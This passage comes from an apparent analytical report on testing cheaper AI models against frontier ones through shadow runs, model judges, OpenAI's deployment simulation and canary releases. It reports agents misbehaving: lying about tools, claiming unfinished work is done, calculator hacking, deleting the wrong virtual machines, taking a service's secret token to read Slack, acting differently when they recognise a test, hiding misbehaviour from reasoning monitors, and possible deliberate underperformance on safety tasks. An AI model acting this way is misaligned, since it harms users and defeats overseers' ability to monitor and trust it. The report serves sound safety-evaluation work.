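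The shop therefore needs a separate, much smaller margin for unauthorised actions. The cheap model's rate of these actions is 1.0 percentage point higher than the frontier model's, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.7, so it would fail with a margin of half a point. Testing for rarer harms requires far larger samples.

Some real numbers are worse than the invented ones. *Beyond Task Completion* found that 27% to 78% of three frontier models' successes on a customer-service benchmark involved some breach, including misstatements to the customer. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of the retail tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%. When only successes without a breach counted, Kimi led by 27% to 16%.

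A real shadow run may produce none of the 12 violations, for example if the program returns a success message for every refund call. A count of zero is reassuring only if the shadow agent met situations where it might misbehave. The program should also count attempts, since a blocked call to a forbidden account still shows what the agent would have done.

### Grading by a model judge

Paying people to grade thousands of cases is expensive, so companies often use a model as the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that such judges misclassified 9% to 24% of runs by agents operating phones. Random errors make two models look more alike. If the judge misgrades a share $e$ of runs, equally often for passes and failures and for both models, a true difference $d$ appears on average as $(1-2e)d$. A 5-point gap would shrink to 4.1 points at a 9% error rate and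 2.6 at 24%. At the 24% rate, with enough cases, a cheap model that is really 5 points worse could pass a test that allows it to be at most 3 points worse.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared 1,085 pairs of agent runs in which one run had a wrong value inserted into its first tool call, such as Manchester instead of London. A program that checked the calls and results found that the insertion raised the error rate by 22.0 points. A panel of three model judges put the increase at 2.5 points. The judges compared the answers with vague references such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so they could not tell whether a temperature was right. A judge in a shadow run has the same problem if it sees only two fluent replies and no order record.

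Judges that choose the better of two answers also respond to features unrelated to quality. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, but only 57% once all summaries had to meet a length limit. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

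By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that order had almost no effect on five judges. But Soumik's judges saw identical answers and could declare a tie, while Zarei and colleagues forced a choice between different summaries of similar quality. When Zarei and colleagues allowed ties and asked the judge to assess each criterion first, order-related disagreement fell by 44% to 65%. A team should therefore allow ties and grade each pair in both orders.

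Soumik found a much stronger preference for formatting. Four of the five judges strongly favoured answers with headings and lists over plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. Llama 3.3 preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. These biases could favour either model tier, since the tiers can differ in the length and formatting of their answers.

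Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's preference for its own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models judging medical answers ranked their own more favourably than outside judges did, and that hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Zarei and colleagues saw no overall self-preference in the one model they could test, so the problem isn't universal. But if the frontier model also serves as the judge, it may favour its own answers over the cheap model's, so a judge from a third company is safer.

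Whether a judge catches unauthorised actions depends more on how much of the run it is given than on how good its judgement is. A refund issued without the required eligibility check can produce exactly the same message as a proper one. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that left the final reply unchanged, a judge given only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

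That judge still missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the final reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. It also did worse on faults that arose naturally. Of 60 runs by a real model, 13 went wrong, and a later run of the judge caught only 6 of those.

In more varied tasks, a model judge may miss violations even when it sees the full transcript. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a judge every tool call and the official grader's code, and it still missed 12 of 27 safety violations. Adding the server's logs didn't help. In the shop's sample, missing violations at that rate would typically reduce the counts from 12 and 2 to about 7 and 1, and a split that uneven arises by chance about 7% of the time. The official grader found the violations by applying fixed rules to the tool calls. The shop can do the same for rules it can state exactly, such as whose login the agent may use, how much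 it may refund and which check must come first, and leave tone and clarity to the model judge.

### Published results

No published shadow comparison of a cheap and a frontier model appears to report safety outcomes. LiteLLM reports that, on its own traffic, the router "matched or beat" the current model on 88.1% of 143 judged turns, so the current model won the other 17. The result doesn't separate the router's wins from ties, so it doesn't show which was better overall. The router came out ahead if it won more than 17 turns, but lost by 12 percentage points if it won none. LiteLLM gives no count of unauthorised actions or other harm.

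Guidance documents recommend shadow runs but don't fill this gap. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) proposes shadow deployments to assess accuracy and safety in high-risk clinical software, but reports no results from one. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* places shadow tests at the top of four layers of agent testing. It gives no advice on how to handle a shadow agent's emails, payments or other writes.

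## Forecasting misbehaviour from past production conversations

OpenAI has tested a method, called deployment simulation, for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models answer old ChatGPT conversations, forecast each model's rate of misbehaviour from the replies, and compared the forecasts with the rates after release. As in a shadow run, the candidate model sees real requests and nobody receives its replies, but the conversations are already over. The study compared successive versions of one model line, not a cheap model with a frontier one.

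### The five steps

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply, in an environment as close to the real product as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A grader model with fixed instructions checks the replies for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
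5. If the company releases the model, the same graders check a sample of its real conversations.

Suppose a user asked for tomorrow's train times and the search tool failed. The current model admitted the failure, but the candidate invents a timetable, which the grader flags as lying about tools. If the grader flags 20 of 10,000 replies, the forecast is 200 per 100,000.

The method assumes that $r(X \to Y) \approx r(X)$, where $r(X \to Y)$ is the misbehaviour rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from conversations with model $Y$, and $r(X)$ is the real rate after $X$ is released.

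Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026, across four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They excluded business accounts, other companies' applications, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe consumer chat. They tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and nine were mostly forms of deception or cheating, such as claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

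The same graders produced the forecast and the observed rate. If a grader misses half of all lies in both samples, the forecast can match the observed rate even though both are half the true rate. The study therefore tests whether the simulation predicts what the graders will find, and the graders' accuracy needs a separate check.

### Forecasts compared with real rates

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first used OpenAI's existing hard-prompt tests, built from past conversations in which models misbehaved. The second assumed that the previous model's rate of misbehaviour would continue.

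The hard prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, this gives 27 changes whose direction each method could predict.

| Change in the real rate | Number of changes | Simulation right | Hard prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the hard prompts did, but the difference is only five cases. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test could only predict a tie. When Williams and colleagues included the behaviours that the hard prompts don't cover, the simulation got the direction of 84% of the large changes right. For smaller changes, it did little better than chance, and a company can't know in advance whether a change will be large.

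The simulation also tended to underestimate how much rates would change. For 10 of the 12 large changes whose direction it got right, the simulated change was smaller than the real one. Hateful replies, for example, rose 3.3-fold between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 but only 1.7-fold in the simulation. Part of this underestimation is a selection effect, because chance has often exaggerated the largest measured changes.

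The results for GPT-5.4 show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
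| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools more than tripled, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. Calculator hacking, where the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web, also tripled. The simulation had predicted that it would nearly disappear, a 21-fold underestimate. The forecast was off by more than a factor of two for five of the 20 behaviours, and all five errors were underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

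Two summary figures make the forecasts look better than they were. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold. Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and common behaviours usually stay common in the next model, so using the previous model's rates as the forecast also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the previous model's rates, with a median error of about 1.5-fold for both.

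The formal test also found no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. For a forecast rate $p$ and an observed rate $\theta$, Williams and colleagues used the score

$$-\left[\theta \log p + (1-\theta)\log(1-p)\right],$$

where lower is better. The simulation scored better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not on average ($p = 0.66$ in the significance test). Common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, so a slightly different list of behaviours could have reversed the result. Its errors were smaller than those of the previous-rate forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9.

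Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered the final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They later corrected two errors in the comparison data. The p-value for the simulation's advantage over the hard prompts was $0.13$ in March, $0.006$ in April and $0.047$ after the corrections. The forecasts made before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

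The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has one success. Williams and colleagues found that auditing simulated conversations would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But they ran the audit after the release, and calculator hacking was fairly common. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

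### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because the old conversations differ from the ones the new model will have. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer prefixes from its own real conversations after release. This splits the total error into two factors:

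$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}} .$$

The first factor compares the same model in the same environment on two sets of conversations. The second compares the simulated model with the real one on conversations from the same period. The errors can cancel, so a forecast can be right by luck, for example if old conversations double a rate and the environment halves it.

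The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed.

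Later results suggest that the environment still matters. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's real behaviour with a simulation on the same model's traffic and found a median error of 1.5-fold. Several errors were too large for chance to explain. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts against real rates because the simulation had changed. The method's main strength is that others can check its forecasts, so it loses much of its value if the measurements change between forecast and release.

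The real rate of the typical behaviour varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that recent conversations are probably the best source of prefixes. For example, a shop that tests a refund agent on summer cases could misjudge how the agent will handle returned Christmas presents.

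Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less often. An outside auditor could therefore use public conversations for rough comparisons, at least of chatbots, but not to check whether a rate is below a strict limit.

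### Evaluation awareness in real and simulated traffic

If a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, the test will underestimate its misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2's real conversations, simulated conversations and traditional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each conversation as real use or a test, and monitors searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested.

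| Measure | Real conversations | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.38% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored | 0.12% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Reasoning that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.20–26.8% (alignment tests only) |

OpenAI reports that the classifier labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. Traditional tests were often obvious from their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations the classifier mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

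The classifier shows whether a test is recognisable, not whether the model recognised it and changed its behaviour. The monitors come closer to measuring that, but only when the model writes down that it suspects a test. The comparison also used an easy case, since GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. If a cheap model continued a frontier model's conversation, the earlier replies might differ from what it would have written, and the study did not test whether that makes the simulation easier to recognise.

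### Simulated tools

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate than chatbots, because the files and services an agent used may have changed since the original task. Giving the candidate live tools is also unsafe, as in a shadow run. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses.

They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, meaning everything the agent did after the user's last message, which could include many tool calls. The tool simulator had four sources of help:

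- The original run. If the new model made the same call as the old one, the simulator could return the same result. For a similar call, it could adapt the old result.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time. The simulator could run commands in this copy and return the real output.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other conversations, showing what each tool's responses normally look like.
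- Read-only access to network services, showing what a real request would probably have returned.

A judge based on GPT-5.4 measured realism by trying to pick the real final turn from a pair, one real and one simulated. It picked the simulated turn 11.6% of the time when the simulation used none of the four extra sources, and 49.5% of the time when it used all four, so the judge could no longer tell them apart. Each source helped on its own, and the benefits added up.

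This is a strong result, but only for this judge, which used the same underlying model as the simulator. The researchers also improved the simulator's and judge's instructions together over eight rounds and used only tasks where they could recover the full state of the code. Comparing simulated and real rates of misbehaviour is a more relevant check. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks, OpenAI found rates that were only just within the margin of error of the real ones.

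The original run is especially useful because it records tool failures. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected ones often lead to misbehaviour. If a shop's refund system rejected a login in the original run, the simulator can reject it again, and the shop can see whether the cheap model looks for the supervisor's password.

OpenAI has since compared one forecast for a coding agent with real use. The GPT-5.6 system card reports that the simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and that monitoring of employees' use found an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the work running on them and may have destroyed unsaved changes. The comparison is encouraging, but the card gives no rates for it. Some of the prefixes also came from an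 earlier version of Sol, and a company would not have such data before first using a model.

### The Codex simulation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a larger comparison of Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models redid the final turn of 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor rated the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission.

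| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning that showed evaluation awareness | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Astra had 53% fewer serious flags. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. But flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one serious case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. A company worried about an agent using someone else's login should therefore check that behaviour separately as well as the total.

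The awareness figures weaken the result. Models showed evaluation awareness in only 0.76% of the original tasks, and Astra's rate in the simulation was almost 13 times as high. The simulated runs were also somewhat easier to recognise than in the first study. A judge mistook Astra's version for the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers that figure more informative about awareness than the comparison with the original tasks, which several different models had handled. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags on tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore can't explain this difference, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

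The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can often recognise highly destructive acts from the actions alone, so this concern applies more to subtle deception than to deleted data. The AI publication Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, the simulation study's first author, as "very worried" that Astra deliberately underperforms on safety-related tasks, which wouldn't show up as a deleted file or a stolen token.

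OpenAI also ran the simulation with GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper alternative to Astra, on 50,319 tasks, which is the closest the system card comes to comparing tiers. GPT-6 Sol received 42 serious flags, or 0.083%, compared with 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. GPT-6 Sol's rate was about a third higher than Astra's, but a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five. GPT-6 Sol received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for moving data to places it should not go, even though its total was lower. OpenAI did not include GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, in this comparison.

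### From model versions to model tiers

Suppose the shop has its cheap model redo 50,000 refund cases that the frontier model handled. Deployment simulation may in one respect be more useful for this comparison than for comparing two versions of the same model, because it had its clearest advantage when rates of misbehaviour changed substantially. GPT-5.4 often misbehaved at about the same rate as GPT-5.2, so a forecast of no change was hard to improve on. Models from different tiers or developers can differ much more, as Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro did in their rates of unauthorised changes.

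The shop should run both models through the same simulation, as OpenAI did with Codex, instead of comparing the cheap model's simulated rate with the frontier model's real one. This removes errors that affect both models equally, but not those that affect only one. If the cheap model often misreads a simulated error message that the frontier model handles well, the comparison will exaggerate the cheap model's faults.

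The old conversations are a bigger problem, because the 2.5-fold limit on errors from conversations applied to two versions of the same model line. A cheap model may write clumsier replies, confuse customers and end up in arguments that don't occur in the frontier model's cases. The shop needs to know how far $r(\text{cheap} \to \text{frontier})$ is from $r(\text{cheap} \to \text{cheap})$, which it can measure only once the cheap model has handled some real cases from the start.

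Regenerating only the last turn also has the same limitation as a replay. The frontier model made all the earlier choices, so the test doesn't show where the cheap model's own choices would have led. Williams and colleagues report no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but those experiments are more relevant to chat than to agents.

The cheap model has more freedom in a long final turn than in a replay. Over 50 steps, it can choose its own path and see the simulated results of its actions. But the original run becomes less useful to the simulator as that path diverges, and Gonuguntla's branched runs suggest this can happen within a few steps. A coding agent's commands can still run in a real copy of the code, but a refund agent that contacts the bank, waits for a reply and tries another account depends on responses the simulator has to invent.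 The 49.5% figure averages over many tasks and doesn't show how realism changes with distance from the original run. A company could measure this by having the judge compare real and simulated steps separately at 5, 20 and 50 steps after the paths diverge.

Companies that buy models also have less information than OpenAI, since they often can't see a model's full reasoning. On WildChat, hiding the reasoning from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar behaviours from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. Not seeing the reasoning may matter more for an agent that hides its intentions than for one that openly uses the wrong login.

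*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a more modest approach, which the bank Nubank uses for its customer-service agents. Nubank runs batches of 100 simulated cases in under ten minutes, with made-up responses from any tool that could change something. The simulation caught failed tool calls and a faulty server setting before customers encountered them. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems and keeping its tools and customer profiles up to date. Nubank uses the simulation to find faults and improve candidates, but relies on results with real customers to decide what to deploy.

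## Canary releases and routers in commercial products

In a canary release, the cheap model handles a small share of live tasks. Unlike a simulation, this can show how customers react to a clumsy refund agent and how much its mistakes cost. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

### Assignment, stopping and rollback

The shop assigns cases to the two models at random, so that on average both get the same mix of easy and hard refunds. If staff gave the cheap model only the refunds that looked simple, it would appear better than it is. Both models also have to run over the same weeks, because customers' requests and the models themselves change. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at one ChatGPT setting, and restored it on 4 February, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.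 Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 at that setting in January and another model in February could have mistaken the effect of the shorter thinking time for a difference between the models.

In *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical release sequence, which their company FlowX.AI uses for business agents. A new version must first beat the old one on a fixed test set. It then takes a share of live traffic, such as 10%, while the old version serves the rest. The same automatic scoring covers both. If the results hold up over a monitoring window, the new version takes all the traffic. If they get worse, the system automatically rolls back to the old version.

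The hard part is deciding how much of a drop in performance to accept. The shop should set that rule in advance, because repeated checking produces false alarms. If two models are equally good and the shop runs a 5% significance test ten times as the data come in, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly finding a difference at least once.

A simple count works better for severe harm. Suppose the frontier model causes severe harm in 6 of every 10,000 tasks, so that an equally safe model would cause about three such events in 5,000. The shop could stop the canary at the eighth event if it occurs within the first 5,000 tasks. This rule would stop an equally safe model only about 1% of the time, and checking after every task adds no false alarms because the count never falls. The rule would stop a model with five times the frontier model's rate 98% of the time, but a model with about twice the rate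 only a third of the time.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two rollbacks. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update four days after announcing it because the model had become overly agreeable. In June 2025, it withdrew a version of o4-mini that was less than a week old because automated monitoring had found an increase in content flags. OpenAI had intended that version to improve the length of replies, so monitoring only length would have missed the problem.

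Rolling back to the old model doesn't recover money the cheap model has already paid out. The shop can limit the damage by starting with small refunds and requiring approval for large ones. The canary then provides evidence only about small refunds, so the shop needs another canary before it raises the limit.

### Real effects and real reactions

In a canary release, customers respond to the cheap model, whereas in a shadow run they respond only to the frontier model. A customer might answer the cheap model's request for a photograph, lose patience with it, or come back the next day because the refund went to an old card. The payment system's rejections are also real. The release is real use, so the model can't behave better because it has recognised a test.

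This makes a canary release useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) explains that offline tests catch known failures, while live monitoring reveals new ones and changes in what users ask for. A canary's result can also become outdated when the prompt changes. In Commey's experiment, adding generic rules to the user prompt cut one small model's score on a document-based test from 26 out of 30 to 9. A shop that rewrites its refund agent's prompt after a successful canary release may therefore need to run another.

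*Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon et al., 2026) also treats live traffic as the final benchmark. Its rollout process, developed at IBM and Red Hat, compares each release with the previous one and tries to separate real declines from normal variation between runs. The process covers quality and speed but not security or safety, so a company that adopts it needs separate checks for unauthorised actions.

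### Shared files, delayed harm and changing requests

Random assignment gives a fair comparison only if one model's tasks don't affect the other's. Suppose a shop's cheap model wrongly writes "identity confirmed" in a customer's file, and the frontier model later reads the note and pays a fraudulent refund. The shop will count that refund against the frontier model. In a canary that randomly assigns each case, with a 10% chance of it going to the cheap model, the frontier model inherits about 90% of the cheap model's bad notes, which makes the cheap model look safer than it is.

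Assigning whole customers, or whole workspaces for coding agents, keeps tasks that share files or memory on the same model. This makes the comparison less precise, since tasks from one customer aren't independent. If each customer sends 20 tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.05, the comparison needs $1 + 19 \times 0.05 = 1.95$ times as many tasks as it would if they were independent.

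Some harm appears only after the monitoring window closes. A customer may not notice a refund to the wrong card until the next bank statement arrives, and a security flaw introduced by a coding agent may go unexploited for months. Harm can also build up gradually. In its work on sensitive conversations, OpenAI notes that an ordinary-looking message may mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. The shop should keep following canary cases after the canary ends, and delay the full release if the harms it fears usually take longer to appear than the window allows.

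After two bad answers from the cheap model, a customer may start phoning the shop with harder questions and use the agent only for simple ones. The model's success rate then rises because its remaining tasks are easier. To avoid counting this as an improvement, the shop should compare results for all the customers it assigned to each model, including those who stopped using the agent. If it is testing a router, it should also count escalated cases in the router's group, even when the frontier model finished them.

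### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose the cheap model completes 10,000 canary tasks without a severe incident. If its true rate of severe harm is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} .$$

Under the statistical rule of three, if $n$ tasks produce no severe incidents, the 95% upper limit on the incident rate is about $3/n$. After 10,000 tasks without a severe incident, the limit is about 3 per 10,000, or 300 in a year of a million refunds. After a clean run on 50 test cases, the size of the test set in Răduță and colleagues' illustrative example, the limit is almost 6%.

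The limit is also valid only if the shop notices every incident. If it detects only a share $d$ of them before the window closes, the limit rises to $3/(nd)$. With delayed complaints and imperfect monitoring, $d$ might be 30%, and the limit for the same clean run would then be 10 incidents per 10,000 tasks.

Showing that one model is more harmful than another takes even more data. OpenAI's Codex simulation flagged serious misbehaviour in about 0.06% of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 0.13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. For a canary with equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

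$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 30{,}000$$

tasks, where $p_1 = 0.0006$ and $p_2 = 0.0013$. The worse model would cause about 40 severe events along the way and the better one about 18.

With a 10% canary, the cheap model would need about 22,000 tasks while the frontier model handled 197,000. A shop with 1,000 refunds a day would need more than seven months, compared with two months for an equal split. The cheap model's group would have about 28 severe events instead of 40, but few companies would wait seven months.

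A canary release is therefore a poor way to measure rare, severe harm. To show that the cheap model is about twice as dangerous as the frontier model, the company has to let it harm dozens of customers. In shadow runs and simulations, the company can give both models the same tens of thousands of tasks without harming anyone. A canary release is better for finding what those methods got wrong, such as a tool that behaves differently in production.

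### Savings and the cost of a serious mistake

In the Switchyard trial, the cheap model saved about 7.4 cents a task compared with the frontier model. One extra $1,000 harm per 10,000 tasks would cost 10 cents a task, more than the saving. If the cheap model saves $s$ dollars a task and a harm costs $H$ dollars, the saving is lost once the extra rate of harm exceeds $s/H$. The table applies this to the 7.4-cent saving and uses the rule of three to show how many tasks the cheap model would have to complete without a harm.

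| Cost of one harm | Extra rate that cancels the saving | Tasks without an event needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 680 | 2,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 13,500 | 40,500 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 1.35 million | 4 million |

A canary can therefore show whether the cheap model makes too many $50 mistakes but not whether it makes too many $100,000 ones, so the company has to prevent those in other ways, such as spending limits and approval steps. The table also makes the cheap model look better than it is, because it leaves out the model's lower success rate.

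Counting warning signs, such as an agent's use of another person's login, can shorten the test. Suppose one in 20 such uses leads to a $1,000 loss. Each use then costs $50 on average, so 2,000 tasks without any such use would be enough. But this requires a reliable estimate of how often the warning sign leads to a loss, and that rate may differ between models. A frontier model might use the supervisor's login to issue the correct refund, while a cheap model might use it to issue an incorrect one.

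### Savings that companies report

Routing has become a large business. *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, which gives customers access to hundreds of models. The evidence that routers save money without losing quality is much weaker than one would expect from that price.

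Several of the best-known claims appear in *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, an article by 潘 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that draws on reporting by The Information. The software company Palantir reports that its routing tool, Evolve, cut the computing cost of one task by 97% by moving it from GPT-5.1 to the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. The saving mostly reflects the price difference between the two models. It doesn't show how well Nano did the task or how many other tasks a company could move in the same way.

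McCarthy Building, a construction company that uses Evolve, reports using 60% fewer tokens in a quarter than a year earlier. But sending a task to a cheaper model mainly lowers the price of each token, not the number of tokens. Evolve also rewrites prompts and stops a request from going to a model twice, and these features probably explain more of the drop than the choice of model does. The company may also have had different work to do. McCarthy could have measured Evolve's effect by leaving a random 10% of its requests on the old system, giving up about a tenth of the saving.

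OpenRouter's figures show which models get chosen, but not whether they were good enough. Customers of its automatic router set their preferred balance of cost and quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The router picks the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and GPT-5.5 about 10% of the time. According to Mills, the five most popular models on OpenRouter as a whole are all open models, and Anthropic has none in the top ten. But OpenRouter attracts customers who want to compare prices, and companies that buy directly from Anthropic don't appear in its rankings. The automatic router also scored well below GPT-5 in Li and colleagues' benchmark, so heavy use of cheap models doesn't show that the router chooses well.

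Cognition, which makes coding agents, has the most informative claim because it covers quality as well as cost. Cognition says its router, which gives simpler work to a "sidekick" agent, matched Claude Fable 5's score on a coding benchmark for 35% less money. Li and colleagues' tests found similar savings, so the claim is plausible, but it is a benchmark result from the company that sells the product. Shriyash Upadhyay, founder of the routing company Martian, warns in 潘's article that sophisticated routers with impressive benchmark scores don't always do as well in practice.

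Falling prices make before-and-after comparisons even less reliable. Mills reports that average token costs have dropped sharply since mid-May 2026 because frontier developers cut their prices. A company that installed a router in May would have seen its cost per token fall by August even if the router did nothing. None of these accounts gives figures for how often the cheaper models took unauthorised actions or caused other harm.

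### The router in ChatGPT

The largest public example of a router is the one in ChatGPT, most of which OpenAI has now removed. It chose between a fast model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The main source for its history is the ChatGPT release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 with automatic switching as the default for all logged-in users |
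| 12 August 2025 | Users can choose "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking" themselves |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI removes automatic switching to the reasoning model for users on the Free and Go plans |
| 17 March 2026 | Automatic switching becomes an option in the settings for paying users |
| 14 September 2026 | OpenAI retires it for Plus and Pro users but keeps automatic switching "for safety purposes" |

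OpenAI explained the December change as a way to "maximize choice". *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives another reason. In four months, the router raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7%, but it also reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users, because users preferred speed to better answers. The summary doesn't give the size of the drop, so outsiders can't weigh it against any gain in accuracy.

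Only a live release can produce this kind of result. A judge grading stored answers would probably have preferred the reasoning model's, regardless of how long they took. OpenAI's conclusion is debatable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that the company should have taught users that slower answers are often better. Daily use is also a poor measure of safety, since a model that flatters people or never refuses a request could score well on it. A company that uses daily use to decide on a rollback needs a separate measure of harm.

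In ordinary ChatGPT chats, the model tier now depends largely on the user's subscription. Since October 2026, most paying users have had GPT-6 Sol, while Free and Go users have had the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Users themselves choose when to use more reasoning.

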